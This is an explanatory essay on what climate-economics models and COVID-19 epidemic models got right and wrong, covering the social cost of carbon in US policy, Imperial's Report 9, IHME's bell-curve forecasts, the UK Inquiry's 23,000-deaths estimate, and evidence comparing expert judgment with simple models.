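Climate scientists also now consider very high climate sensitivity less likely. The studies that Pindyck used in 2013 implied about a 5 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C, whereas in 2021 the IPCC judged that sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C. But moderate warming could still cause enormous economic damage. Weitzman's argument doesn't give a usable figure for how much to spend, but it shows that leaving out catastrophe biases an analysis toward doing too little.

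### What the models did establish

Defenders of the models point out that every model simplifies. Like Epstein, they add that experts have models in their heads anyway. Pindyck answers that guesses are easier to hide in a large computer model than in an expert's opinion. He compares the climate models to the "Limits to Growth" models of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as resources ran out. Those models looked scientific because they ran on a computer, but they left out how rising prices lead people to use less and find substitutes.

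DICE is small enough to avoid the worst of this. Because Nordhaus had made the model public, Hänsel's team could find the faulty carbon cycle, replace it and measure the effect. Barrage and Nordhaus argue that adding detail often makes a model less useful, and that a simple model shows the trade-off between present and future consumption more clearly.

They also found that different models give similar values for the social cost of carbon once they use the same discount rate. Pindyck makes almost the same observation and concludes that "there is hardly any need for a model." He is right that the agreement doesn't validate the damage estimates, since many modellers rely on the same studies. But comparing the models did show that the answer depends mainly on the discount rate, and therefore that much of what looked like a technical dispute was a disagreement about ethics.

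Some conclusions also hold despite the disagreement. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the average global carbon price is about $6 a tonne. Even with a 5 percent discount rate, their social cost of carbon is five times that. So someone who accepts Nordhaus's damage function and rejects Stern's ethics should still want much stronger climate policy than the world has.

The exact target matters less in these models than one would expect from the debate over it. Compared with current policies, the best path in DICE-2023 raises the present value of the world's consumption by $120 trillion, and a path that stays below 2°C raises it by $107 trillion. The difference is about 0.2 percent of the total present value of consumption. Both figures assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, so real policies would achieve less.

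Pindyck would accept a carbon tax of $21 or $33 a tonne as a starting point that governments could adjust as they learned more. He got those numbers from the US government, which had calculated them with the models he was criticizing.

### The social cost of carbon in Washington

US agencies began using the social cost of carbon after a court ruling on fuel-efficiency standards in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). When an agency proposed a rule that would cut emissions, it multiplied the tonnes avoided by the official value and counted the result as a benefit. The Obama administration set up a working group, which ran DICE and two other models. Pindyck reports that the group used 3 percent as its central discount rate because all its members could accept it, without claiming it was correct.

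| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of CO2 | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | 21 | 3% | worldwide |
| Obama, 2013 | 33 | 3% | worldwide |
| Trump, 2019 | 8 | 3% | US only |
| Trump, 2019 | 1 | 7% | US only |
| Biden, 2021, for emissions in 2030 | 89 | 2.5% | worldwide |
| Biden, 2023, for emissions in 2030 | 140 | 2.5% | worldwide |
| Biden, 2023, for emissions in 2030 | 380 | 1.5% | worldwide |

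(The estimates use dollars of different years, and the value rises for later emissions, so only the Biden rows are directly comparable.)

The estimate fell under Trump because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted only damage inside the United States and added a 7 percent discount rate, not because of any discovery about the climate. Its models and assumptions were otherwise similar to those of Obama's working group. The rise under Biden came partly from newer research and methods, which raised the estimate from $89 to $140 at the same 2.5 percent discount rate. Lowering the rate to 1.5 percent then raised it to $380.

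Counting only domestic losses and counting global losses both have serious defenders. A US agency answers to Americans, which is a reason to count only their losses. But most of the harm from any country's emissions falls on other countries, so if every government counted only its own country's losses, they would all cut emissions too little.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly required it. His stated reason, in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), was that the uncertainties were "too great". The uncertainties he listed included future growth, population, discount rates and whether greenhouse gas emissions are changing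 the climate at all, which the IPCC considers settled. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the order ended the use of the Biden administration's best-known figure, $190 a tonne.

Much of Clark's reasoning resembles Pindyck's, but Clark reaches the opposite conclusion. Pindyck thought that not knowing the damage was a reason to insure against it. Clark's guidance leaves the damage out of the cost-benefit total, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero, lower than any figure in the table. Like the reservoir council, an agency can often decide despite a wide range of estimates. If a rule's other benefits already justify it at $1 a tonne, or it still fails at $380, the agency doesn't need a better estimate.

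The EPA soon applied the new approach. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the agency's proposal to scrap carbon limits for power plants put no money value on the resulting climate damage. On 12 February 2026 Trump revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. That finding had required the government to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges. The EPA finalized the power-plant repeal in September 2026, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*.

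### How one country's data changed a damage estimate

Researchers can estimate damage functions from records of weather and growth, which answers the charge that the functions are invented. *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz (*Nature*, April 2024), did this with four decades of data from about 1,600 regions. It projected that climate change would lower the world's income by 19 percent within 26 years, a loss of $38 trillion a year by 2049, and by 62 percent by 2100 if emissions stayed high.

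The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the study's results into the climate scenarios it published in November 2024. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that the study was later retracted because of errors.

In August 2025, other researchers pointed out in *Nature* that the 62 percent estimate was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. They traced the difference to anomalies in Uzbekistan's economic data from 1995 to 1999, as Woodward and Ballard (2025) explain in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62 percent to 23 percent.

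One country could matter this much because extreme observations strongly influence a statistical fit, and a projection to 2100 compounds the error. Over 75 years, a 62 percent loss of world income means about 1.3 percentage points less growth each year, and a 23 percent loss means about 0.35 points less. An error of less than one point in annual growth therefore accounts for the gap between the two estimates. Refitting the model with each country left out in turn is a standard sensitivity check that would have exposed the problem before publication.

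The Potsdam authors accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data and changed their method, which lowered the estimated loss at mid-century only from 19 to 17 percent. The uncertainty changed more, with the range for mid-century damage widening from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent, according to the retraction notice reproduced by the conservative website Legal Insurrection (2025). The probability that damage under high and low emissions would be distinguishable by 2050 fell from 99 to 90 percent. The authors judged these changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that the authors would submit a new version for peer review.

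Even the critics' 23 percent is about five times the 4.4 percent loss of world output that DICE-2023 projects for 2100 under current policies, although it applies to a hotter world. Researchers also disagree about whether the data can support any such estimate. Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute, argued that the original results were not statistically significant, because regions whose economies move together don't provide independent evidence. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision hadn't fixed this. It allows for links between neighbouring regions but still ignores many strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone.

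## What did epidemic models get right and wrong during COVID-19?

Epidemiologists who modelled COVID-19 often found out within weeks whether they were right, which rarely happens with climate damage functions because the losses they describe mostly lie decades ahead. The COVID-19 models ranged from three short equations to simulations of every household in Britain. Governments consulted them when deciding whether to close schools and confine people to their homes.

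### Three equations and half a million deaths

The simplest standard model of an epidemic, SIR, divides the population into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I), and recovered or dead (R). It assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else at the same rate and that nobody catches the disease twice.

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which one infected person infects others when everyone else is susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people stop being infectious. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune.

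As the disease spreads, more of an infected person's contacts are already immune, so each case produces only R0 × S new ones. Infections start to fall once that product drops below one, which happens when the immune share of the population passes

1 − 1/R0

Epidemiologists call this the herd immunity threshold. If R0 is 2.4, it is 58 percent.

The epidemic doesn't stop at the threshold, because many people are still infectious at that point and each of them infects almost one more. To find where it does stop, divide the first equation by the third. This gives dS/dR = −R0 × S, so S = e^(−R0 × R). At the end nobody is infected, which means that S = 1 − R. Writing z for the share of people who ever catch the disease,

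z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

The final-size equation gives z, the share of the population that is eventually infected. When R0 is 2.4, z is about 0.88. In a population of 65 million, roughly that of Great Britain, a disease that kills 0.9 percent of the people it infects would kill about 514,000.

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published a far more elaborate calculation in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The team simulated individuals in households, schools and workplaces. In the simulation, an epidemic without any controls would infect 81 percent of the population and kill 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

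| R0 | Share infected in SIR | Deaths in SIR | Deaths in Report 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 466,000 | 410,000 |
| 2.2 | 84% | 494,000 | 460,000 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 514,000 | 510,000 |
| 2.6 | 90% | 529,000 | 550,000 |

(Great Britain, with no controls and no change in behaviour. The SIR figures assume 65 million people and a fatality rate of 0.9 percent.)

The near-perfect match at an R0 of 2.4 is partly luck, since the simulation infects fewer people than SIR does, but their results never differ by more than about a seventh. Anyone who accepted the values of R0 and the fatality rate could have worked out the famous number on a pocket calculator.

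Those two values were uncertain, and the fatality rate mattered more. Ferguson and colleagues gave the fatality rate a 95 percent range of 0.4 to 1.4 percent, which means 230,000 to 800,000 deaths in the SIR calculation. In *Five ways to make models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues called the estimate of 510,000 deaths spuriously precise because the range of 410,000 to 550,000 came from varying only one parameter.

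### What the detailed simulation added

SIR has no households or hospitals, so it can't compare closing schools with quarantining families. The simulation could compare them once the team had assumed how people would respond to each measure, such as that half of households would comply with quarantine and that closing schools would increase contacts in the community by a quarter.

Some of the results were hard to guess. Isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their households for three months reduced total deaths by 31 percent. When social distancing for everyone was added over the same three months, deaths fell by only 13 to 19 percent in total. The stricter package left more people susceptible when it ended, and the epidemic came back.

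The estimates of demand for intensive care mattered most for policy. The best package of measures for slowing the epidemic without stopping it would have cut peak demand by two-thirds and halved deaths, but about 250,000 people would still have died, and peak demand would have been at least eight times what hospitals could supply. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain doubled the estimate of demand. Under the old estimate, the peak would still have been about four times capacity, so letting the virus spread slowly would have overwhelmed hospitals even if the new estimate was double the true figure.

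Imperial College London's Report 9 concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. This meant pushing the reproduction number below one and keeping it there until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later. The report also warned that nobody knew whether a society could keep this up, and it did not weigh the economic or ethical costs.

The timing in Report 9 was less reliable than the totals. The team assumed that new infections seeded in each country doubled every five days. Their R0 of 2.4 and their average of 6.5 days between a person's infection and the infections they cause imply that infections within the country doubled about every 5.1 days (6.5 × log 2 / log 2.4). The real epidemic grew faster. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, later estimated that R0 in England was 2.8, and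 other estimates of the early doubling time were close to three days. Over two weeks, infections grow 7-fold if they double every five days and 25-fold if they double every three.

The final-size equation does not include time, so faster growth barely changes the eventual death toll, but it does leave less time to decide. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than the government had thought.

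Critics also attacked the quality of the simulation's code. The team released files that reproduce the report's tables, and *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon) records that these files passed an independent check. A successful rerun shows that the numbers follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

### A condition that readers dropped

In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Many readers took this scenario for a forecast. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a paper critical of lockdowns, lists it among "initial predictions" and has the deaths occurring by mid-April. In Report 9, intensive care would only start to overflow in mid-April, and daily deaths would peak after about three months.

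Dropping the condition also made Ferguson appear to change his mind. In late March 2020 he told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. He was describing an epidemic under lockdown, but some commentators took this as a retraction. The 20,000 figure was much closer to a forecast than his earlier number, and it was badly wrong. Knock and colleagues estimate that 48,600 people died in England alone by 1 July.

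Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths in Britain cannot be checked against the actual death toll, because it assumed that nothing would be done to slow the epidemic. Its inputs have held up fairly well. Knock and colleagues estimated a fatality rate of 1.0 percent at the start of the first wave and a higher R0 than Report 9 used. The projection's weak point is the assumption that people would keep meeting each other as usual while hundreds of thousands died.

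### When people respond to the danger

A small change to SIR shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that people cut their contacts as deaths rise, so that when d people die each day, contacts fall to 1/(1 + d/100) of their normal level. (The 100 is invented for illustration.) The reproduction number is then

R0 × S / (1 + d/100)

Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible (S is close to one) and R0 is 2.4, the effective reproduction number equals one at 140 deaths a day. Infections fall when deaths go above that level, because people stay at home, and rise when deaths drop below it and people relax. The country therefore gets a long plateau at about 51,000 deaths a year instead of one huge wave. In practice, deaths follow infections by about three weeks, so people would react late and deaths would swing above and below the plateau.

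The level at which daily deaths plateau depends heavily on how easily people are frightened, which epidemiologists can't measure in advance, but not on the fatality rate. If the disease were twice as deadly, people would tolerate half as many infections, and the same number would die each day. In an ordinary SIR model, deaths would double. This uncertainty is structural, so varying R0 or the fatality rate within the original equations would not reveal it.

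Ferguson and colleagues expected people to change their behaviour on their own, but their baseline left this out. Comparing that baseline with a lockdown therefore overstates the lockdown's effect, because people would have taken some precautions anyway. Sweden is the usual example. The economist David Paton, writing for UnHerd (2025), notes that the Imperial team's models predicted enormous losses there without a lockdown, whereas Sweden ended up with one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe. Swedes changed their behaviour, and their government introduced some measures. Sweden's record is therefore good evidence against using the baseline to predict what happens in a country without a lockdown, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody took precautions.

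Fear also undermines the opposite policy of letting the virus spread until the population reaches herd immunity. If people cut their contacts whenever hospitals fill up, the country approaches herd immunity very slowly, and the hospitals stay full until a vaccine arrives.

The baseline also affects estimates of cost. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) subtract the UK's recorded deaths from the half a million projected in Report 9 and get at most about 300,000 lives saved, or 3 million years of life at ten years each. They put extra borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion, which is about £333,000 for each year of life saved. The body that approves treatments for the National Health Service normally accepts a cost of up to £30,000 per year. If frightened people would have stayed at home without being told to, the measures saved fewer lives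 but also caused less of the economic loss. Wood and colleagues accept that some of the damage would have happened under any policy. Nobody can say which correction is larger without knowing how people would have behaved.

### A bell curve fitted to deaths

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began publishing projections for US hospitals in March 2020. Its first model had no transmission in it. The team fitted a curve to the count of deaths, and the curve for daily deaths had the shape of a bell:

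daily deaths = A × e^(−(t − m)² / 2s²)

A is the height of the peak, m its date and s its width. The bell curve is symmetric, so deaths must fall as fast as they rose.

On 8 April IHME projected about 60,000 deaths in the United States by 4 August, with a range of roughly 31,000 to 127,000. White House officials had been citing the model, and the new figure was welcome because it was lower than earlier ones. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April. By 4 August it had recorded more than 150,000, above the top of the range.

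American deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen, then rose again in the summer. No choice of A, m and s can make a bell curve fall more slowly than it rose or rise a second time, so the range couldn't include what happened. The range reflected uncertainty about the curve's parameters, but not about whether a bell curve was the right shape. Report 9's dates were off, but it predicted that transmission would rebound when measures ended, because its equations tracked how many people were still susceptible.

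IHME switched to a model that included transmission in May. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that the later version beat a simple benchmark by 21 percent. It was still overconfident, as ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time did so 59 percent of the time.

### How well the forecasts did

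Cramer and colleagues could measure this because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts had set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Each week, universities, companies and individuals submitted forecasts of deaths for the next four weeks, and the hub combined them into a single "ensemble" forecast. The evaluation covers 79 weeks and 28 models, including the ensemble and the benchmark, which used last week's deaths as its forecast for next week.

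Nine of the 27 models compared with the benchmark did no better than it did. The ensemble did best, with 39 percent less error than the benchmark on a score that penalizes both misses and needlessly wide ranges. Its 95 percent ranges contained the outcome 90 percent of the time, but those of three individual models did so only about a third of the time.

The ensemble ranked first for a particular state and week less often than any other model, but it was the only model that ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Health officials have to pick a forecast before they know which model will be right, so they should prefer a model that is consistently good to one that is occasionally the best. Some of the best models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so more data did not guarantee accuracy. Models that fitted trends did about as well as models of transmission.

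All the methods performed poorly when forecasts mattered most, generally predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Errors were about 76 percent larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that distance were three to four times as large as at one week.

For longer horizons, some of the same researchers founded the Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020. It asked several teams to model the same four scenarios, which usually combined two assumptions about one unknown (such as high or low vaccine uptake) with two about another (such as a more or less contagious variant). *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) checked the assumptions and the projections separately. A projection can be wrong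 because its scenario never happened or because the model was bad, and only the second is the modeller's mistake.

Of the 19 assumptions that the researchers could check, 14 enclosed the true value. But new variants made the scenarios obsolete in half of the 14 published rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. In the weeks when a scenario was still close to reality, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the number of deaths 78 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the typical single model. The ensemble had 58 percent less error on deaths than a model that assumed no change. However, it correctly predicted only 24 percent of the periods when numbers rose.

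Combining models helps when their errors differ, which is Levins's point about independent lies, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make. In 2021 the scenarios included good estimates of how contagious the Delta variant was, but the ensemble still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than anyone had assumed and that people had become less cautious during a quiet early summer.

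### The Omicron scenarios in England

The Omicron variant reached England in late November 2021 and spread extremely fast. On 18 December the government's modelling advisers said deaths could peak at 600 to 6,000 a day if ministers added nothing to the existing rules on masks, working from home and vaccine passes. The cabinet met two days later and decided against further restrictions in England. Deaths peaked in January at an average of fewer than 300 a day, less than half the low end of the advisers' range.

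Omicron was much milder than Delta in a population with so much immunity, but the scenarios that attracted most attention had assumed it would be about as severe. People had also cut back on socializing before Christmas without being ordered to.

Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, why the scenarios left out a milder variant. Analysts at JP Morgan had modelled one and concluded that hospitals could cope. Medley replied that his group generally modelled what it was asked to, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that required a decision.

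Leaving out the mild case deprived ministers of information they needed. They were deciding whether to act at all, so they needed to know how likely it was that doing nothing would be fine. The omission also made the range of 600 to 6,000 look misleadingly like the full range of possibilities. The modellers did have some reason for it, since they had only days to work and a minister doesn't need a plan for a scenario that requires no action.

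The American scenario hub handled the same variant better. It made severity one of its two unknowns, so officials could compare projections for a milder and a harsher Omicron. The true values fell between the hub's assumptions, and the projections tracked the wave well for three months. Howerton and colleagues credit early data from South Africa and unusually stable behaviour during the period, so some of this success may not carry over to other waves.

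British ministers misunderstood the scenarios from epidemic models throughout the pandemic. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions" (Johnston 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The Inquiry found that ministers had failed to grasp the difference between scenarios and predictions.

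### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry had a similar problem itself when it published its findings on how the UK's governments had made decisions, on 20 November 2025. Its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), said that lockdown should have begun a week before 23 March 2020, and that "modelling shows" England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave. The report's executive summary went further, claiming that modelling "has established" the reduction. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* stated outright that the week's delay "led to" 23,000 more deaths.

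Knock and colleagues fitted a model to deaths, hospital records, tests and blood samples from seven regions of England, then reran the first wave with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400), which means it prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Locking down a week later raised deaths to 132,800.

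By simple arithmetic, if infections double every five days, introducing every measure a week earlier makes the wave 62 percent smaller. Knock and colleagues estimated a smaller reduction, 47 percent. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found 74 percent fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June.

In February 2026 the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticized how the Inquiry had presented the 23,000 figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it objected that "established" overstated the certainty. It had also learned from Ferguson that the model started both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the effect of starting both earlier, but the Inquiry had attributed all of it to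 the compulsory lockdown.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the wording was "too definitive". He defended the finding, saying that the Inquiry had based it on all the evidence it heard and used the model only as an illustration.

Other critics reject the number altogether. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics quoted by Johnston, object that the model relies on untestable assumptions and that no journal had reviewed it. The second objection is mistaken, because Knock and colleagues published the analysis in *Science Translational Medicine*. Paton cites a review in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 percent on average. But governments tended to lock down when their epidemics were getting worse, so such comparisons are hard to interpret.

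The more serious challenge is that infections may no longer have been growing on 23 March. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and found that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown. Wood cautions that this isn't proof, and that it doesn't show what would have happened without a lockdown.

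Knock and colleagues found the opposite, but their model allowed the trend in transmission to change only at set dates tied to major policy changes. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model, whose simplest version tracks 684 quantities in each region. When they let transmission vary more freely and changed some of the assumed delays, they found that the reproduction number had probably fallen below one some days before lockdown. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if lockdown had started on a different date.

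The estimate of 23,000 deaths avoided also covers only the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. Some of those 23,000 deaths might therefore only have been postponed.

Both sides can nevertheless accept that acting a week earlier would have saved many lives. If Wood is right, the voluntary measures were already reversing the epidemic's growth, and introducing them on 9 March would have prevented many infections even without a compulsory lockdown. The Inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

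## What separates the uses of models that helped from those that misled?

The uses that helped differed from those that misled in how each answer depended on its assumptions and what people took the answer to mean. Accuracy alone doesn't separate them. Report 9 underestimated how fast the British epidemic was growing, yet it gave ministers a sound warning about hospitals. The Omicron scenarios for England drew on almost two years of data but served ministers less well. Six questions help to check for these differences.

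| Question to ask about a model | A case that shows why |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion survive a change of equations as well as of parameters? | The team that projected US deaths in April 2020 varied the height, date and width of a bell curve but never its shape, and the real death toll ended up outside their range. |
| Does the result turn on something people can measure before they decide? | Experience in Italy and Britain doubled the estimate of demand for intensive care just before ministers had to choose. |
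| Would the decision change within the plausible range? | If a US regulation already pays for itself at $1 a tonne of CO2, the agency doesn't need a better estimate of climate damage. |
| Do the omissions all push the answer the same way? | The Omicron scenarios left out both a milder variant and people's own caution, and each omission raised the projected deaths. |
| Can opponents run the model? | Critics found the faulty carbon cycle in DICE because Nordhaus had made the model public. |
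| Is it clear whether the output is a forecast or a scenario? | Many readers took 510,000 British deaths for a forecast, although Report 9 assumed that nobody would change their behaviour. |

Anyone can ask these questions before the outcome is known. For example, the bell curve's flaw was already visible in April 2020. But the questions come from the same cases that illustrate them, so those cases can't confirm that the questions separate helpful uses from misleading ones. A model could also satisfy all of them and still be wrong.

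The test about equations is the hardest to apply, because nobody can list every equation that might be right. In practice, a critic changes the assumption the answer depends on most. The case for net-zero CO2 emissions holds up well under such a change.

A model can still provide a bound if its omissions all bias the result in the same direction. If a cost-benefit model that leaves out climate catastrophes still supports a carbon price much higher than today's, including them would strengthen that conclusion.

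Sometimes a model's answer depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, and different plausible values lead to different decisions. The model can't settle the decision then, but it may help people see what they disagree about, as the climate models did with the discount rate.

### Mistaking the model for the world

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean a hypothetical world in which people know their equations perfectly and judge simulations against other simulations. If 5 percent of a model's runs end in disaster, the probability of disaster in model-land is 5 percent by definition. Anyone who repeats that figure as a fact about the real world is assuming, usually without noticing, that the model's structure is perfect.

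The IPCC avoided this mistake in 2013. Climate models gave a 90 percent range for the global temperature in 2100, but the IPCC's authors, some of whom had worked on those models, judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. More simulations couldn't have produced this correction, because it concerned what all the simulations might be missing.

Before the crisis of 2007–2008, many central banks relied on economic models with no financial sector, so a banking collapse could not happen in those models. Thompson and Smith call such an event a "Big Surprise" and want modellers to estimate how likely one is.

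Thompson and Smith also make a mathematical argument about errors in a model's equations. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow until the forecast is useless, so forecasters run the model from many slightly different starting points. A tiny error in the equations can do similar damage, which Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect, and varying the starting points doesn't correct it. Forecasters can put a probability distribution on starting conditions because those are numbers, but an equation is a function, and it isn't clear how anyone could spread probability sensibly over all the functions that might be right.

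This argument still allows some long-range predictions, because a total or an average can be predictable when the detailed path isn't. Climate models have imperfect equations and can't predict the weather on a particular day in 2080, but they consistently predict that warming rises almost linearly with total emissions.

Thompson and Smith see two ways out of model-land. For weather-like tasks, forecasters can test the model repeatedly against outcomes that weren't used to build it. Such tests show, for example, that a detailed weather forecast for a date a year away contains less information than the historical record for that time of year. For climate-like tasks, experts have to say how far they trust the model and where they expect it to fail, as the IPCC did.

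Neither route justifies relying on a model just because it is the best available. Thompson and Smith were helping a network of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reliable several days ahead, long enough for the charities to act. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expected to tell the charities to set the forecast aside and decide on other grounds.

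### Is the alternative a worse model in someone's head?

People usually defend flawed models with Epstein's point that everyone already uses some model, whether or not they write it down. When critics ask whether a modeller can validate a model, Epstein suggests asking them, "Can you validate yours?" Even Pindyck sees some value in written models and praises the early climate models as teaching devices.

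This defence combines two claims. One is that a written model is easier to criticize, which is plainly true of a small model but less true of one with hundreds of equations. The other is that a written model gives better answers than judgment does, which researchers have tested.

In a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared expert judgment with very crude models. In one comparison, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to the University of Oregon's graduate program in psychology had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. Dawes then put each applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. This sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings. The committee's correlation is based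 on only 23 students, but other studies gave similar results.

| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

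(Average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.)

For the column of random weights, Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of weights for each study and fixed only their direction, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. These models did at least as well as the experts because the exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though the first gives more weight to Y and the second to X.

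Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at and bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and rated the overall severity. Their ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model that used the features they recorded did.

These results support simple models for tasks like the ones studied, where the researchers had many similar cases with known outcomes and knew whether each factor raised or lowered the outcome. Correlations also tend to be higher when a model puts cases in the right order, but they would be the same if every prediction were ten times too high. Dawes's evidence is therefore a good argument for using a points system to decide which AI systems to inspect first. It gives much less support to a model's estimate that the chance of a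 catastrophe is 2 percent rather than 20.

Studies of epidemics tested how well people judge the size of quantities as well as their order. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts from 32 people over 21 weeks, with a median of six people per forecast. They compared the crowd's combined forecast with an ensemble of about five models. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11 percent lower than the ensemble's on cases but 26 percent higher on deaths.

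This pattern makes sense because new cases depend on policies and behaviour that people can read about in the news, while deaths follow from earlier cases after a delay that a model can calculate. The crowd adapted fastest when German cases stopped rising in November 2020, shortly after the government announced a partial lockdown. But the crowd was badly overconfident about cases. Its 90 percent ranges contained the outcome 55 percent of the time two weeks ahead and 38 percent four weeks ahead.

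*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study with 90 participants, found that neither the crowd nor the models forecast clearly better. The crowd's forecasts of cases two weeks ahead had 5 percent more error than the models' when the researchers scored the raw numbers, but 9 percent less when they scored the logarithms. Raw scores mostly reflect errors near the peak, whereas logarithmic scores give more weight to proportional errors at other times.

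Results for Ebola were similar. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each specialist distributed 20 chips, each representing a 5 percent probability, over possible numbers of cases in each area. Their combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of two mathematical models, but the models tended to rank areas by risk better. The specialists gave Beni district no chance of reaching 20 cases in January 2020, and it had 22.

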